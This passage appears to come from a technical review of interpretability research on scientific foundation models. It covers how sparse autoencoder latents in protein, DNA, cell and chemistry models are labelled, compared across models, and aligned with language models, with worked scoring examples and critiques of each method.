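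Whitfield and colleagues also found that training data and computation had more effect than parameter count on which concepts could be read linearly. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) seems to contradict this. It reports that SAEs for a version of ESM-2 with 3 billion parameters had latents for 233 of 476 biological concepts, while SAEs of the same size for the 8-million-parameter version had latents for only 72 to 95. The two studies measured different things, since a probe can combine many directions to read a concept, while the SAE count requires a single latent that fits it. The larger ESM-2 also used far more computation in training, so its advantage may not come from its parameter count. An auditor comparing a large and a small protein model should still expect the small model's dictionary to lack many of the large one's concepts.

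### Models of cells and DNA

Single-cell models take as input how strongly each gene is active in a cell. Two of them, Geneformer and scGPT, differ in architecture and in how they encode gene activity, though *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports that their sparse autoencoder dictionaries have the same broad organisation. In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) compared the two models' representations of about 320 genes at a time using canonical correlation analysis, the second step of SVCCA. The average correlation was 0.80. With the representations aligned this way, 72% of genes in one model had the same gene as their nearest match in the other, compared with 40% when they were aligned by rotation alone.

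Yet none of 19 other methods could reliably match each gene in one model to its counterpart in the other, and their success rate was below 1%. Kendiukhov concludes that the models share the shape of gene space but not the exact positions of genes. The more likely reason for the gap is that canonical correlation starts from a list of known matches, while several of the failed methods, such as Gromov–Wasserstein transport, use only the shapes of the two spaces. If so, even two models of the same genes can't be aligned without some shared reference points, and an auditor with a text model and a protein model would have fewer. An AI system ran this study and tested 141 hypotheses, of which fewer than 15 survived the strictest controls, so the exact figures need replication.

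Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, then tested causal roles by switching off SAE latents in one layer and measuring the effect on latents in later layers. He found 1,142 pairs of biological themes, such as DNA repair and cell division, that were connected in both scGPT and Geneformer, 10.6 times as many as expected by chance. This is better evidence of shared function than matching activity would be, but it concerns themes rather than individual latents. On the same cells, the typical effect in scGPT was about twice as strong as in Geneformer. In a comparison with experiments that suppress genes in living cells, the connections predicted the right direction of change only 56.4% of the time, so the models may both encode which genes are active together without encoding how genes affect one another.

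Models can also be compared by the inputs their predictions depend on. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) traced predictions of cell type back to individual genes in scGPT and in Cell2Sentence, a family of language models retrained on cells written as lists of gene names. In both families, the genes that mattered most were often known markers of the cell type, much more so than the most active genes. Also in both, markers shared by two similar cell types contributed little on their own and became informative only together with other genes. However, the predictions came from probes that the researchers had trained on the same cell-type labels, which could have created some of this agreement.

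DNA models would be a harder test because their training data differ more. *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (2026) describes five models. One was trained only on the human reference genome, another on DNA from 24 species of animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and a third on 8.8 trillion letters of DNA, including some from bacteria and viruses. If training data affect DNA models as strongly as they affect models of materials, two DNA models may share fewer features than ESM-2 and ESM-3 do.

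## Labelling scientific models from databases of known biology

Finding matching latents in two protein models, as Steenwyk did in ESM-2 and ESM-3, doesn't show what those latents respond to. But biologists have spent decades recording what the parts of proteins and genomes do, and researchers can use these records to label latents. They can train an SAE on a scientific model, run both on sequences that experts have annotated, and look for annotations that coincide with each latent's activity. The forum post *Sparse autoencoders for single cell models* points out that this gives biology an outside check on features, and that language models mostly lack such a check.

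Labelling features from databases needs no reference model, so the auditor can skip finding recurring features, matching them and carrying their labels over. She still has to test whether the labels hold under intervention and check how much of the model they leave out.

### Scoring a latent against annotations

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) developed a scoring procedure that several later studies adopted. They trained SAEs on all six layers of the 8-million-parameter ESM-2, using activations from 5 million protein sequences, with 10,240 latents for each 320-neuron layer. They then converted annotations for 50,000 proteins from Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of a large protein database, into yes-or-no labels for every amino acid, covering 433 concepts such as binding sites, domains and short motifs.

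The scoring works as follows:

1. Divide the latent's strengths by the highest one found in the 50,000 proteins, so that they run from 0 to 1.
2. Pick a threshold from 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and treat the latent as "on" wherever its strength is above it.
3. Compute precision, the share of "on" amino acids that carry the annotation.
4. Compute recall, the share of annotated domains in which the latent is on at least once.
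5. Combine the two: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
6. Keep the threshold with the highest F1.

A latent and a concept count as a match if their F1 is above 0.5 in each half of the protein set.

Suppose that the annotated proteins contain ten zinc fingers, each 25 amino acids long, and that an invented latent behaves like this:

| Threshold | Amino acids "on" | Of those, in a zinc finger | Zinc fingers reached | Precision | Recall | F1 |
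|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 30 | 10 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.15 | 40 | 24 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 18 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 14 | 6 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

The best threshold is 0.5, so the latent gets the label "zinc finger" with a score of 0.85.

Counting recall by domain greatly raises the latent's score. At the same threshold, the latent is on at only 18 of the 250 amino acids in zinc fingers, so ordinary recall, counted by amino acid, would be 0.07 and F1 would be 0.13. Simon and Zou had a good reason to count by domain. One of their latents is clearly a reliable detector of tyrosine recombinase domains, since it fires on two positions in every such domain they tested and nowhere else. But its ordinary recall was 0.011 because those domains are hundreds of amino acids long.

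The more lenient version of recall raises the number of concepts with a matching latent. *PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) applied similar scoring to Boltz-2, which predicts the structures of proteins together with the molecules they bind. In one layer, 53% of concepts had a matching latent when recall was counted by whole complex, compared with 29% by individual position.

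The cut-off of 0.5 is also lenient. A latent that activates in every annotated domain needs a precision only just above one third to pass, so nearly two thirds of the amino acids that activate it could lie outside the concept.

### From neurons to latents

In the best layer of ESM-2, 2,548 latents matched at least one concept, and the latents in a single layer covered up to 143 concepts. By comparison, at most 46 neurons per layer matched a concept, and they covered no more than 15 concepts. Simon and Zou take this as strong evidence that the model stores concepts in superposition.

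The counts of 46 matching neurons and 2,548 matching latents exaggerate the difference, because each layer has 32 times as many latents as neurons. Proportionally, 14% of neurons and 25% of latents matched a concept. The range of concepts matched is better evidence, although a larger set of latents also has more chances to match each concept.

The extra chances alone don't produce the matches. When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights as a control and trained new SAEs on the result, no latent matched any of the biological concepts. Hundreds of latents still responded to particular amino acids, so a latent that responds to one amino acid isn't evidence that a model has learned anything.

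Some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in the database. One latent activates on a single position in the Nudix box motif. Among the proteins that activated it strongly, only one lacked the Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot, and a second database, InterPro, lists the motif for that protein. Another latent pointed to a missing domain annotation in the same way. Simon and Zou used a latent to propose binding sites in bacterial enzymes with none on record, but nobody had yet tested these proposals in a laboratory.

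Many latents that match a database label mainly detect which family a protein belongs to. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports that ESM-2 represents a protein with both generic latents and latents specific to one protein family. MIT News reported that the features most likely to appear in another study were protein family and certain functions. *RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model trained to fold proteins, reports that most of the model's labelled latents detect a family or domain and fire on only a few amino acids in each member.

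Adams and colleagues trained linear probes on the latents to predict properties related to function, such as whether a protein tolerates heat and where in the cell it ends up. The probes identified parts of the sequence that biologists already knew to matter. The probes also used some latents with no known function, which the researchers treat as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms.

### Labels written by language models

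Fewer than 20% of the latents in ESM-2 match a Swiss-Prot concept. Simon and Zou therefore asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, to describe 1,200 of the latents. For each latent, Claude received a table of proteins that activated it to different degrees, with their database entries and the amino acids where the latent was active. Claude wrote a description and then used it to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the latent. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72, and it hardly depended on whether the latent matched a Swiss-Prot concept.

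That is a real test, but Claude had access to each protein's database entry and predicted only the highest activation in the protein. A description could therefore pass by naming the right protein family, even if it was wrong about which part of the protein matters.

AI agents described every latent in a dictionary for ESMC, a protein model with 6 billion parameters, according to Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview*. The agents were built on GPT-5, according to Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*. The dictionary has 16,384 latents, including 3,096 for structural motifs, 2,984 for binding sites and 1,189 for catalytic function.

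GPT-5 wrote these labels, but nobody matched any of its features with ESMC's. GPT-5 learned biology from human text and can summarise evidence about a latent in the same vocabulary, much as a biologist would. This kind of labelling would still work if the two models had no features in common, so an English label on a protein latent is no evidence for universality.

Labelling every latent with a language model may not be better than labelling 20% of them from Swiss-Prot. A latent gets a Swiss-Prot label only if it passes a numerical test, whereas a language model can write a plausible description of almost any list of proteins. People found patterns even for random directions in BERT, and language models may be just as prone to the same error.

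Hu and colleagues used the ESMC latents to sort 974 microbial enzymes into 161 classes. A simple classifier given only the list of most active latents got 79% right, and one also given their strengths got 86%. Searching for the most similar known sequence got 80%, and counting short stretches of sequence got 57%. In a harder test, they left out each of 60 classes in turn and used a classifier to predict the broad type of reaction. It was right 48% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

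This is good evidence that the latents contain information about function, but not that their descriptions are correct. The classifier never read the descriptions, so it would have scored the same if GPT-5 had described every latent wrongly. Hu and colleagues looked at only the few most informative latents for each type of enzyme, and the descriptions of those do fit the chemistry. For example, the latent most informative about hydrolases (enzymes that split molecules with water) has a description of the catalytic site typical of many hydrolases.

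### Labels from geometry

A protein's shape can provide labels where databases have none. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (August 2026), Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee tested whether local shape predicts where a latent fires. They again used the smallest ESM-2, along with AlphaFold's predicted structure for each protein. They took a window of 21 amino acids around each position and computed 44 numbers to describe it, including how sharply the chain bends and twists, how many contacts it makes and roughly which amino acids it contains. They then trained a classifier for each latent to predict from these numbers where the latent fires.

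They then shuffled the "on" positions within each protein 100 times to see how well the classifier would do by chance. They scored the classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The score expected by chance is about 0.01, because a typical latent fires on about 1% of the amino acids in a protein.

| Layer | Latents that shape predicts better than chance | Of those, score above 0.3 | Of those, score above 0.6 |
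|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 5% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 93% | 18% | 6% |
| 6 | 94% | 8% | 1.6% |

In the first column, the dictionary looks almost fully explained, but the other columns show that shape is a weak predictor for most latents. With so many amino acids, even a slight association is statistically significant. An auditor should therefore check how well a label predicts a latent, not just whether it beats chance. Setlur and colleagues make the same distinction and focus on the latents that score above 0.3.

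Accurate geometric labels can be more precise than database labels. Four latents in layer 4 matched the same ATP-binding domain in InterPro but fire on different parts of it, such as the middle of a helical region or the connections between two such regions. Geometry also helps with proteins that have no annotations. For 4% of the layer 6 latents that fired on sequences from uncharacterised microbes, the classifiers trained on Swiss-Prot still had a median score above 0.5.

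Using one network's predicted structures to explain another network is somewhat circular. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge this and checked a small set of latents against experimental structures.

### Building the labels into the dictionary

Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, start from the complaint that a single latent often mixes several concepts, so any label chosen afterwards is ambiguous. Their SAE reserves one latent for each concept on a list and leaves the rest to learn whatever helps reconstruction. Training minimises

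reconstruction error + λ₁ × annotation error + λ₂ × ontology error

The annotation error comes from probes that predict which concepts apply to a protein. Each reserved latent must read the activation along the same direction as its probe, and the reconstruction error can change the latent's scale but not that direction. The ontology error penalises directions that conflict with known relations between concepts, such as one function being a special case of another.

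Liu and colleagues found that the SAE tended to leave the reserved latents unused and reconstruct activations with the others. They added a rule that when a probe gives its concept a probability above 0.5, the value of the latent reserved for that concept must be at least the average value of the unreserved latents. If that average is 2 and the reserved latent's value is 0.5, the rule raises the value to 2.

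The reserved latents fitted biological concepts better than the latents of ordinary SAEs did, and Liu and colleagues could use them to steer the protein model. But the method makes the dictionary weaker evidence of what the model represents. In an ordinary SAE, a latent for zinc binding is some evidence that the model represents zinc binding separately, because the SAE wasn't trained to find it. ProtSAE has such a latent because zinc binding was on the list of concepts, and the latent contributes to the reconstruction partly because a rule forces it to.

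### DNA models

Researchers have labelled latents in DNA models in much the same way. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* used Simon and Zou's domain-based F1 to compare Evo2's latents with known biological concepts. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* describes a benchmark of human genome annotations. Evo2's latents were easier to interpret than its raw activations in 42 of the benchmark's 55 tests. In 26 of those, F1 was above 0.7. Training the SAE on several species and on longer stretches of DNA helped it recover human annotations.

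HyenaDNA is a much smaller model that learned only from the human reference genome. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) compared its latents with annotations of chromosome 14. They found latents for single DNA letters and for the short sequences bound by transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on or off. Precision was fairly high, but recall varied a lot. The single-letter latents are not very interesting, since a network with shuffled weights would probably have them too. The binding-site latents are better evidence, though a control with random weights would strengthen it.

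*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) independently tested an Evo2 latent that the model's developers had associated with prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA. The test used 80 bacterial genomes with 386 known prophages. In some genomes the latent fired cleanly on the prophages, but in others it was noisy or fired elsewhere. After smoothing and filtering, the latent scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo2's activations and about 0.79 for the best conventional tool.

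A latent not trained to find prophages found them nearly as well as a classifier built for the purpose, so its label is good on average. However, the label would still mislead an auditor who relied on it in one of the noisy genomes.

The study closest to an auditor's work is *Decode-gLM* (2025), which examined Nucleotide Transformer, a DNA model whose developers had left viral genomes out of its training data. The SAEs nevertheless contained a latent for an enhancer (a stretch of DNA that increases a gene's activity) from a virus called CMV. *Decode-gLM* traced the signal to contamination in the reference databases, so the label exposed training data that was not supposed to be there. An auditor looking for traces of people in a scientific model would hope for a similar discovery, but this one was possible because the enhancer was already in the annotations.

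*Hidden State Genomics* reports less encouraging results for a version of the same model. Labels based on correlation were inconsistent across the model's 24 layers, and the paper concludes that they are not enough to support causal claims.

### Cell models and the test for regulation

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov trained an SAE on each of Geneformer's 18 layers and scGPT's 12, which gave 82,525 working latents for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. Since these models read genes instead of sequences, he labelled latents by enrichment. He took the 20 genes that activate a latent most strongly and tested whether they overlap with a known set, such as the genes for DNA repair, more than expected by chance.

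Suppose a model reads 2,000 genes, 40 of which belong to DNA repair, and six of a latent's top 20 genes are among those 40. Twenty random genes would include 0.4 DNA repair genes on average, and the chance of six or more is about 1 in 700,000, so the latent would almost certainly be labelled "DNA repair". Yet its other 14 top genes would have nothing to do with DNA repair. Enrichment shows that an association exists but gives little indication of how much of the latent it explains.

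Sets from five databases provided at least one label for 52% of Geneformer's latents and 31% of scGPT's. In one layer of scGPT, 99% of latents were associated with at least one cell type, which again suggests that significance is easy to reach.

The labels cover standard topics in cell biology, such as cell division and immune signalling. Kendiukhov asked whether Geneformer had also learned which genes regulate which others. Two genes may be active together because one regulates the other or because a third regulates both, and a model trained on measurements of ordinary cells could perform well without distinguishing these cases.

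His test used an experiment in which biologists suppressed genes one at a time in living cells. He picked 100 of these genes, including 48 transcription factors whose targets are listed in the TRRUST database. For each gene, he ran 20 treated cells through Geneformer and noted which latents changed compared with untreated cells. If the model had learned what a transcription factor controls, the latents that changed should be enriched for its known targets.

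Suppressing a gene changed at least one latent in 92 of the 100 cases, but the changed latents matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors.

The SAE might have caused the poor result, because it had been trained on a single line of cancer cells. Kendiukhov trained another on a mixture that included immune, kidney and lung cells, but the number of transcription factors that passed rose only to 5 of 48. He concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer itself. The result looks even weaker when the two tests are compared, because none of the three transcription factors that passed the first test passed the second.

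This fits with his circuit tracing, in which the connections between latents predicted the direction of real changes little better than chance. But the test may also be too insensitive to detect regulatory knowledge. On average only 2.5 latents responded to each suppressed gene, and TRRUST lists only a fraction of the true targets. The second SAE also had the same size and sparsity as the first, so the dictionary could still be part of the problem. He ran the test only on Geneformer, so there is less evidence for the conclusion about scGPT.

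A latent labelled "negative regulation of cell differentiation" may only reflect which genes tend to be active together, even though an auditor could read the label as evidence that the model has learned cause and effect.

### Missing and correlated annotations

Latents without a label can still be important. Migliorini and colleagues looked for the latents that best predicted Boltz-2's estimates of how tightly a molecule binds to a protein. Most of the top ten at each layer fired on the molecule, and the researchers couldn't label these latents because annotations for such molecules are scarce.

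Kendiukhov tested whether the unlabelled latents in Geneformer are noise. Between 95 and 98.5% of them belong to groups of latents that are active together and include labelled ones. However, each layer has only 6 to 12 groups, and they contain nearly all its latents, so an unlabelled latent would almost inevitably share a group with labelled ones. He acknowledges this and claims only that most of the unlabelled latents are not random noise.

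*RumiFold* treats its label scores as lower bounds, because a missing annotation counts against a latent. Incomplete databases do lower scores, but scores can also be too high, since many annotations occur together. In ESM-2, three latents got the label for the barrel-shaped part of one kind of bacterial receptor. The first scored 0.998 and does pick out that receptor. The other two scored 0.793 and 0.611, well above the cut-off, but they respond to barrel-shaped proteins in general, so their label is too narrow, though it is the closest concept available.

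Using only biological labels could also hide traces of human choices, which are what an auditor most wants to find. Biologists study some organisms and protein families far more than others, which shapes the databases that protein models learn from. If a model had a latent for "proteins that people like to study", it would fire mostly on the heavily studied families, and the scoring could name it after one of them. The procedure would not suggest a human explanation, because every available label is biological.

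### Labels under intervention

Most of these labels describe when a latent fires, and researchers have tested very few of them by changing the latent. Simon and Zou tested a simple case, using three latents in ESM-2 that fire on the pattern in collagen-like proteins, which have a glycine at every third position. They gave the model a short sequence with a glycine and, three positions later, a masked amino acid. Strengthening the three latents only at the glycine raised the model's predicted probability of glycine at the masked position as well. Three other latents, which respond to glycine in general, affected only the position where the researchers changed them.

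| Study | Model | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou | ESM-2 | Strengthened 3 latents for repeating glycines | Glycine became more likely three positions later |
| Setlur and colleagues | ESM-2 | Removed latents with geometric labels, 200 in all | Predicted contacts often shifted in the labelled property more than for control latents |
| *Decode-gLM* | Nucleotide Transformer | Strengthened a latent for antibiotic resistance | Predictions moved towards a known resistance mutation |
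| Kendiukhov | Geneformer | Removed 50 well-labelled latents, one at a time | The typical latent affected genes matching its label 2.4 times as much as others |
| Kendiukhov | scGPT | Same | No difference (ratio 0.98) |

The scGPT result is hard to interpret because the original gene activity values had been lost and Kendiukhov replaced them all with 1. In Geneformer, only 30 of the 50 latents affected their labelled genes more than twice as much as other genes, even though he had chosen latents with plenty of annotations. Those 50 latents make up less than 0.1% of the atlas.

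More complex concepts are harder to test because the researcher has to know what the model should output when the concept is stronger. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this problem by steering the version of ESM-2 inside a structure predictor and measuring how the predicted shape changes. Goodfire reported only early signs of success at steering Evo2 to design new protein structures, and found it considerably more complex than steering a language model.

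## Labelling scientific models by matching them to language models

Biological databases have no labels for concepts such as persuasion and trust, so an auditor might want to borrow labels from a language model's dictionary. Matching latents by firing pattern requires running both models on the same inputs, but a language model reads text and a protein model reads strings of amino acids. The protein model's outputs don't help much either, because they are vectors that a separate classifier has to translate into statements about function (*Protein as a Second Language for LLMs*, 2025).

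A researcher could look for strings that both the protein model and the language model can process, pair each protein with a written description, or try to align the two models' activation spaces without matched inputs.

### Strings that both models can read

Molecules are the easiest case, because language models and chemical models can both read SMILES strings. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) notes that particular patterns in these strings correspond directly to chemical substructures. Edamadaka and colleagues found that language models given SMILES strings arrange small molecules much as chemical models do. An auditor could run one model of each kind on the same million molecules, record each latent's highest activation on each molecule, and correlate the latents across models.

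Many of the matches would probably be uninformative. The string CCO may activate a language model's latents for chemical notation or capital letters, but a label such as "chemical formula" would be true of every input. A more interesting match, such as a latent for drinking, might appear if the model associates CCO with ethanol. But the model would mainly form such associations for molecules that people have written about, so the labels would partly reflect how well known a molecule is.

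Amino-acid strings are harder, and developers who want language models to work with proteins usually train them further. For example, *PPI2Text* (2026), a paper on describing how two proteins interact, tests a version of the language model Qwen3 that reads raw amino acids as new, trainable tokens. Any latents that such a model gains from proteins would have no labels from ordinary text. The auditor would have to label them first, which is the same problem she has with the protein model.

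### Pairs of objects and descriptions

The auditor could instead run the protein model on a sequence and the language model on a description of the same protein. With enough pairs, she could correlate the two models' latents, as Zhou and Salhan planned to do with translated sentences.

Scientific data paired with text is plentiful. *BioVERSE* (2025) takes protein descriptions from Gene Ontology terms, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do and where, and keeps only those with experimental support. For molecules it uses chemical names and captions, and for cells it uses descriptions that language models wrote from metadata. *Open World Knowledge Aided Single-Cell Foundation Model with Robust Cross-Modal Cell-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes a dataset of 32 million cells paired with text, but the text comes from only nine items of metadata per cell, such as its type and tissue of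 origin. The survey *LLM4Cell* (2025) finds that models linking cells to text depend heavily on curated collections.

The protein descriptions therefore come from the same kind of annotation that Simon and Zou used to label latents directly. If a protein latent matches a language model's latent for zinc because the descriptions mention zinc, the auditor has obtained a database label indirectly. The language model does add background knowledge, so a description of a neurotoxin might activate a latent for poison even if the word "poison" never appears. This knowledge is the main thing matching could add, but it can also produce misleading labels.

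Shu, Duan and colleagues (2024) used such pairs to align whole representations in *Aligning Large Language Models and Geometric Deep Models for Protein Representation*. They compared three language models, which read descriptions of proteins, with four models of protein structure. To map both kinds of activation into one space, they trained small networks called projection heads. They scored alignment as the average cosine similarity between a protein's structure and its description, minus the average absolute similarity for mismatched pairs.

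| Structure model | Score with trained heads | Score with untrained heads |
|---|---|---|
| ScanNet | 0.32 to 0.39 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| GearNet | 0.30 to 0.35 | −0.03 to −0.02 |
| GVP | 0.08 to 0.14 | −0.03 to 0.00 |
| GAT | −0.07 to −0.05 | 0.00 |

An untrained head is in effect a random map, and even two identical models would score about zero if each went through a different random map. The last column therefore doesn't support Shu and colleagues' conclusion that the models have no meaningful alignment without training. The trained scores are more informative because they show that the structure models and the descriptions share some information that carries over to test proteins. For ScanNet, GearNet and GVP, the score rose with the size of the language model.

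Rare proteins aligned less well than common ones, which Shu and colleagues connect to scientists having studied some proteins more than others. If so, an auditor's matches would be most reliable for the proteins that biologists have studied most. The catalogue also lists some proteins several times under different names, so some pairs counted as mismatches were matches.

Finding the right description for a particular protein is harder. *Aligning Proteins and Language* (2025) gives examples of searches among 100 captions. For one protein the true caption ranked fourth, and for another it ranked 60th, which is no better than guessing.

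Training the protein model's embeddings themselves gives a closer fit. *Prot2Text-V2* (2025) uses contrastive training, which pulls each protein's embedding towards its own description and pushes it away from others. After this training, the embeddings of test proteins closely matched their own descriptions. But an auditor wants to know what the original model had learned, and this training changes the representation to suit the text. For example, *ELISA* (2026) found that CellWhisperer, a model trained on cells paired with text, did well on queries that describe cell types in words but had lost detail about individual genes.

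None of these studies matches individual latents. *SAVERA* (2026) comes closer, using captions to align the sparse features of a vision model with those of a language model. No one appears to have done the same with a language model and a model of proteins or cells.

### Alignment from geometry alone

Two models might arrange the same concepts so similarly that we could match the concepts from their arrangement alone. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of matching on text embedding models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Their method, vec2vec, takes a million vectors from each of two models. Each model's vectors come from different passages, so vec2vec never sees the same passage in both forms.

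To translate a vector x from model 1 to model 2, vec2vec computes

F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x)))

where A₁ maps x into a shared space, T is a network used for every model, and B₂ maps the result into model 2's space. F₂ translates in the other direction, and R₁(x) = B₁(T(A₁(x))) goes into the shared space and back to model 1. Training combines four losses, each applied in both directions:

- *Reconstruction*, ‖R₁(x) − x‖², penalises information lost on the way through the shared space.
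- *Cycle consistency*, ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖², penalises a translation that doesn't return to x when translated back.
- *Vector space preservation* keeps the similarities between pairs of translated vectors consistent with the space they have moved into.
- An *adversarial loss* comes from extra networks that try to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones. The translator does well when they can't. Similar networks compare the two models' vectors inside the shared space.

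Each loss alone would allow wrong answers. A translator could satisfy cycle consistency while scrambling the vectors reversibly, or satisfy the adversarial loss while producing realistic vectors for the wrong passages. In Jha and colleagues' tests on one pair of models, the translated vector was closest to the correct one out of 8,192 in 91% of cases. The rate fell to zero when they removed any one of vector space preservation, cycle consistency or the adversarial loss in the shared space.

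Across 20 combinations of five text models, the figure was 82 to 100%. On medical records, which are unlike the training text, it ranged from 1 to 100%. The researchers also translated to and from CLIP, which learned from captioned images, and got between 0 and 72%. That test used only text, so it didn't test translation between words and pictures. They limited their conjecture to models with the same training objective and the same kind of data, but a language model and a protein model usually share neither.

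Vec2vec was unreliable in later tests. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) measured the share of candidates that lie closer to a translated vector than its true match does. A score of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Vec2vec averaged 0.41 between text models and was generally close to chance between images and captions. Jha and colleagues had trained vec2vec from several starting points and kept the best run, but an auditor with no matched pairs couldn't tell which run was best.

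Schnaus and colleagues proposed a simpler method, GeoWarP:

1. Sort a sample of each model's vectors into 30 clusters.
2. Pair the clusters one to one so that the similarities between clusters agree as well as possible.
3. Repeat this on 30 samples and use the averaged result to guess which individual vectors correspond.
4. Fit a Procrustes rotation to the guessed pairs, use it to improve the guesses, and repeat 100 times.

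GeoWarP was almost perfect between text models, so these models share enough geometry to be matched, and vec2vec's problems came mostly from its training. Kendiukhov's failure to match genes across two cell models may have a similar cause. One of his methods, Gromov–Wasserstein transport, also scored near chance on these text models when it started from random or uniform guesses.

GeoWarP averaged 0.154 when matching images to captions, which means that about 6,200 of the 40,504 candidate captions were closer to an image, on average, than its own caption. For CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, the average was about 24 captions. GeoWarP mostly recovers the type of scene and the broad category of object, which is consistent with Koepke and colleagues' finding that image and text models agree on categories but not on details. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does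 It Mean?* (2026), which also compares vision and language models, leaves other kinds of data as an open question.

Schnaus and colleagues then tried scientific data. The table gives some of their results.

| What the two sides represent | Score (0 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|
| Crystals, in two sizes of one interatomic potential | 0.001 |
| Gene activity and accessible DNA in the same blood cells | 0.089 |
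| Gene activity in human and in mouse cells | 0.338 |
| Tissue images and gene activity | 0.369 |
| Mass spectra and molecules | 0.475 |
| Brain recordings and words | 0.498 |
| Galaxy images and spectra | 0.574 |

Only the brain recordings were matched to language, and the match was no better than chance, although that test had just 149 words. Some of the representations don't come from neural networks. The gene data are mostly principal components, and the molecules are represented by fingerprints computed with a fixed formula, so these results show more about the data than about what models learn. No text model was tested against a protein model.

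The similarity of the two spaces, measured on matched inputs, explained 69% of the variation in how well these alignments worked. An auditor can't compute this similarity without matched pairs, and Schnaus and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably tell from unpaired data whether two spaces are similar enough to align. Even a few pairs are worth using. On images and captions, GeoWarP with 20 pairs matched or beat five of seven other methods with 1,000.

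A bigger problem for an auditor is that GeoWarP assumes both collections contain the same kinds of thing. Suppose a text model has clusters for metal, membranes and persuasion, and a protein model has clusters for metal, membranes and helices. If helices happen to be as far from metal and membranes as persuasion is, and metal and membranes are equally far apart in both models, then pairing persuasion with helices fits perfectly. If the distances differed, the fit would be worse, but GeoWarP would still pair persuasion with a protein cluster. The adversarial loss in vec2vec has the same flaw, since it rewards the translator for making every text look like a protein, whatever the text is about.

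### A match with a misleading label

A label borrowed from a language model can be wrong even when both models receive the same inputs and their latents are highly correlated. Suppose an auditor runs a language model and a chemical model on 1,000 molecules, 200 of which contain a nitro group (a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms). A language model latent labelled "toxic to people" fires on 180 of the molecules with a nitro group and on 20 others. A latent in the chemical model detects nitro groups, so it correlates strongly with the language model's latent and would wrongly receive the label "toxic to people".

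| | Nitro latent fires | Nitro latent silent |
|---|---|---|
| "Toxic to people" fires | 180 | 20 |
| "Toxic to people" silent | 20 | 780 |

If both latents are either on or off, their correlation is

(180 × 780 − 20 × 20) / √(200 × 800 × 200 × 800) = 140,000 / 160,000 = 0.875

This looks like an excellent match, because it is higher than the median of 0.77 that Ognev and colleagues found between the best-matching latents of two SAEs for the same language model. If the auditor scored "toxic to people" as a database label, the label would get an F1 of 0.9. She could then wrongly report that the chemical model has learned what harms people, although its latent represents only an arrangement of atoms.

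Some sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents in chemistry language models detect functional groups, which are small groups of atoms with characteristic chemistry. *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared SAE latents with neurons as detectors of 14 functional groups and found that the latents did better, especially for rare groups. For one kind of carbon that occurs in 0.8% of the training molecules, the best latent had an F1 of 0.933, compared with 0.079 for the best neuron. Ablation experiments also showed that the model needs some of these latents to write the corresponding group.

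The auditor could discover her mistake by looking at the 40 molecules on which the two latents disagree. The chemical model's latent fires on all 20 that have a nitro group and on none of the 20 that don't. She could also score other labels, such as "contains a nitro group", which would get a perfect F1 score. Software can check for this property with SMARTS, a notation for chemical patterns that *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) uses to label latents. Or she could separate the two properties by choosing 100 new molecules of each of the four kinds in the table, and the correlation would then be zero.

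An intervention might not reveal the error. If she strengthened the latent, the chemical model would generate more molecules with nitro groups. If these resembled the first 200, the language model would classify about 90% of them as toxic, and the label would seem to have passed a causal test. She would have to check whether strengthening the latent also makes other toxic groups more likely.

The nitro group is an easy case because chemists have a name for it. When the target latent detects something nobody has named, the auditor has no better label to compare with the one borrowed from the language model.

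### Language models that describe activations

Researchers can also train a language model to describe another model's activations, instead of matching latents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes LatentQA, which fine-tunes a language model on activations paired with questions and correct answers. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the prompt contains a question and placeholder tokens, and the researchers insert the target model's activations at the placeholders. They can also insert the direction of an SAE latent, so an auditor could in principle ask about one latent at a time.

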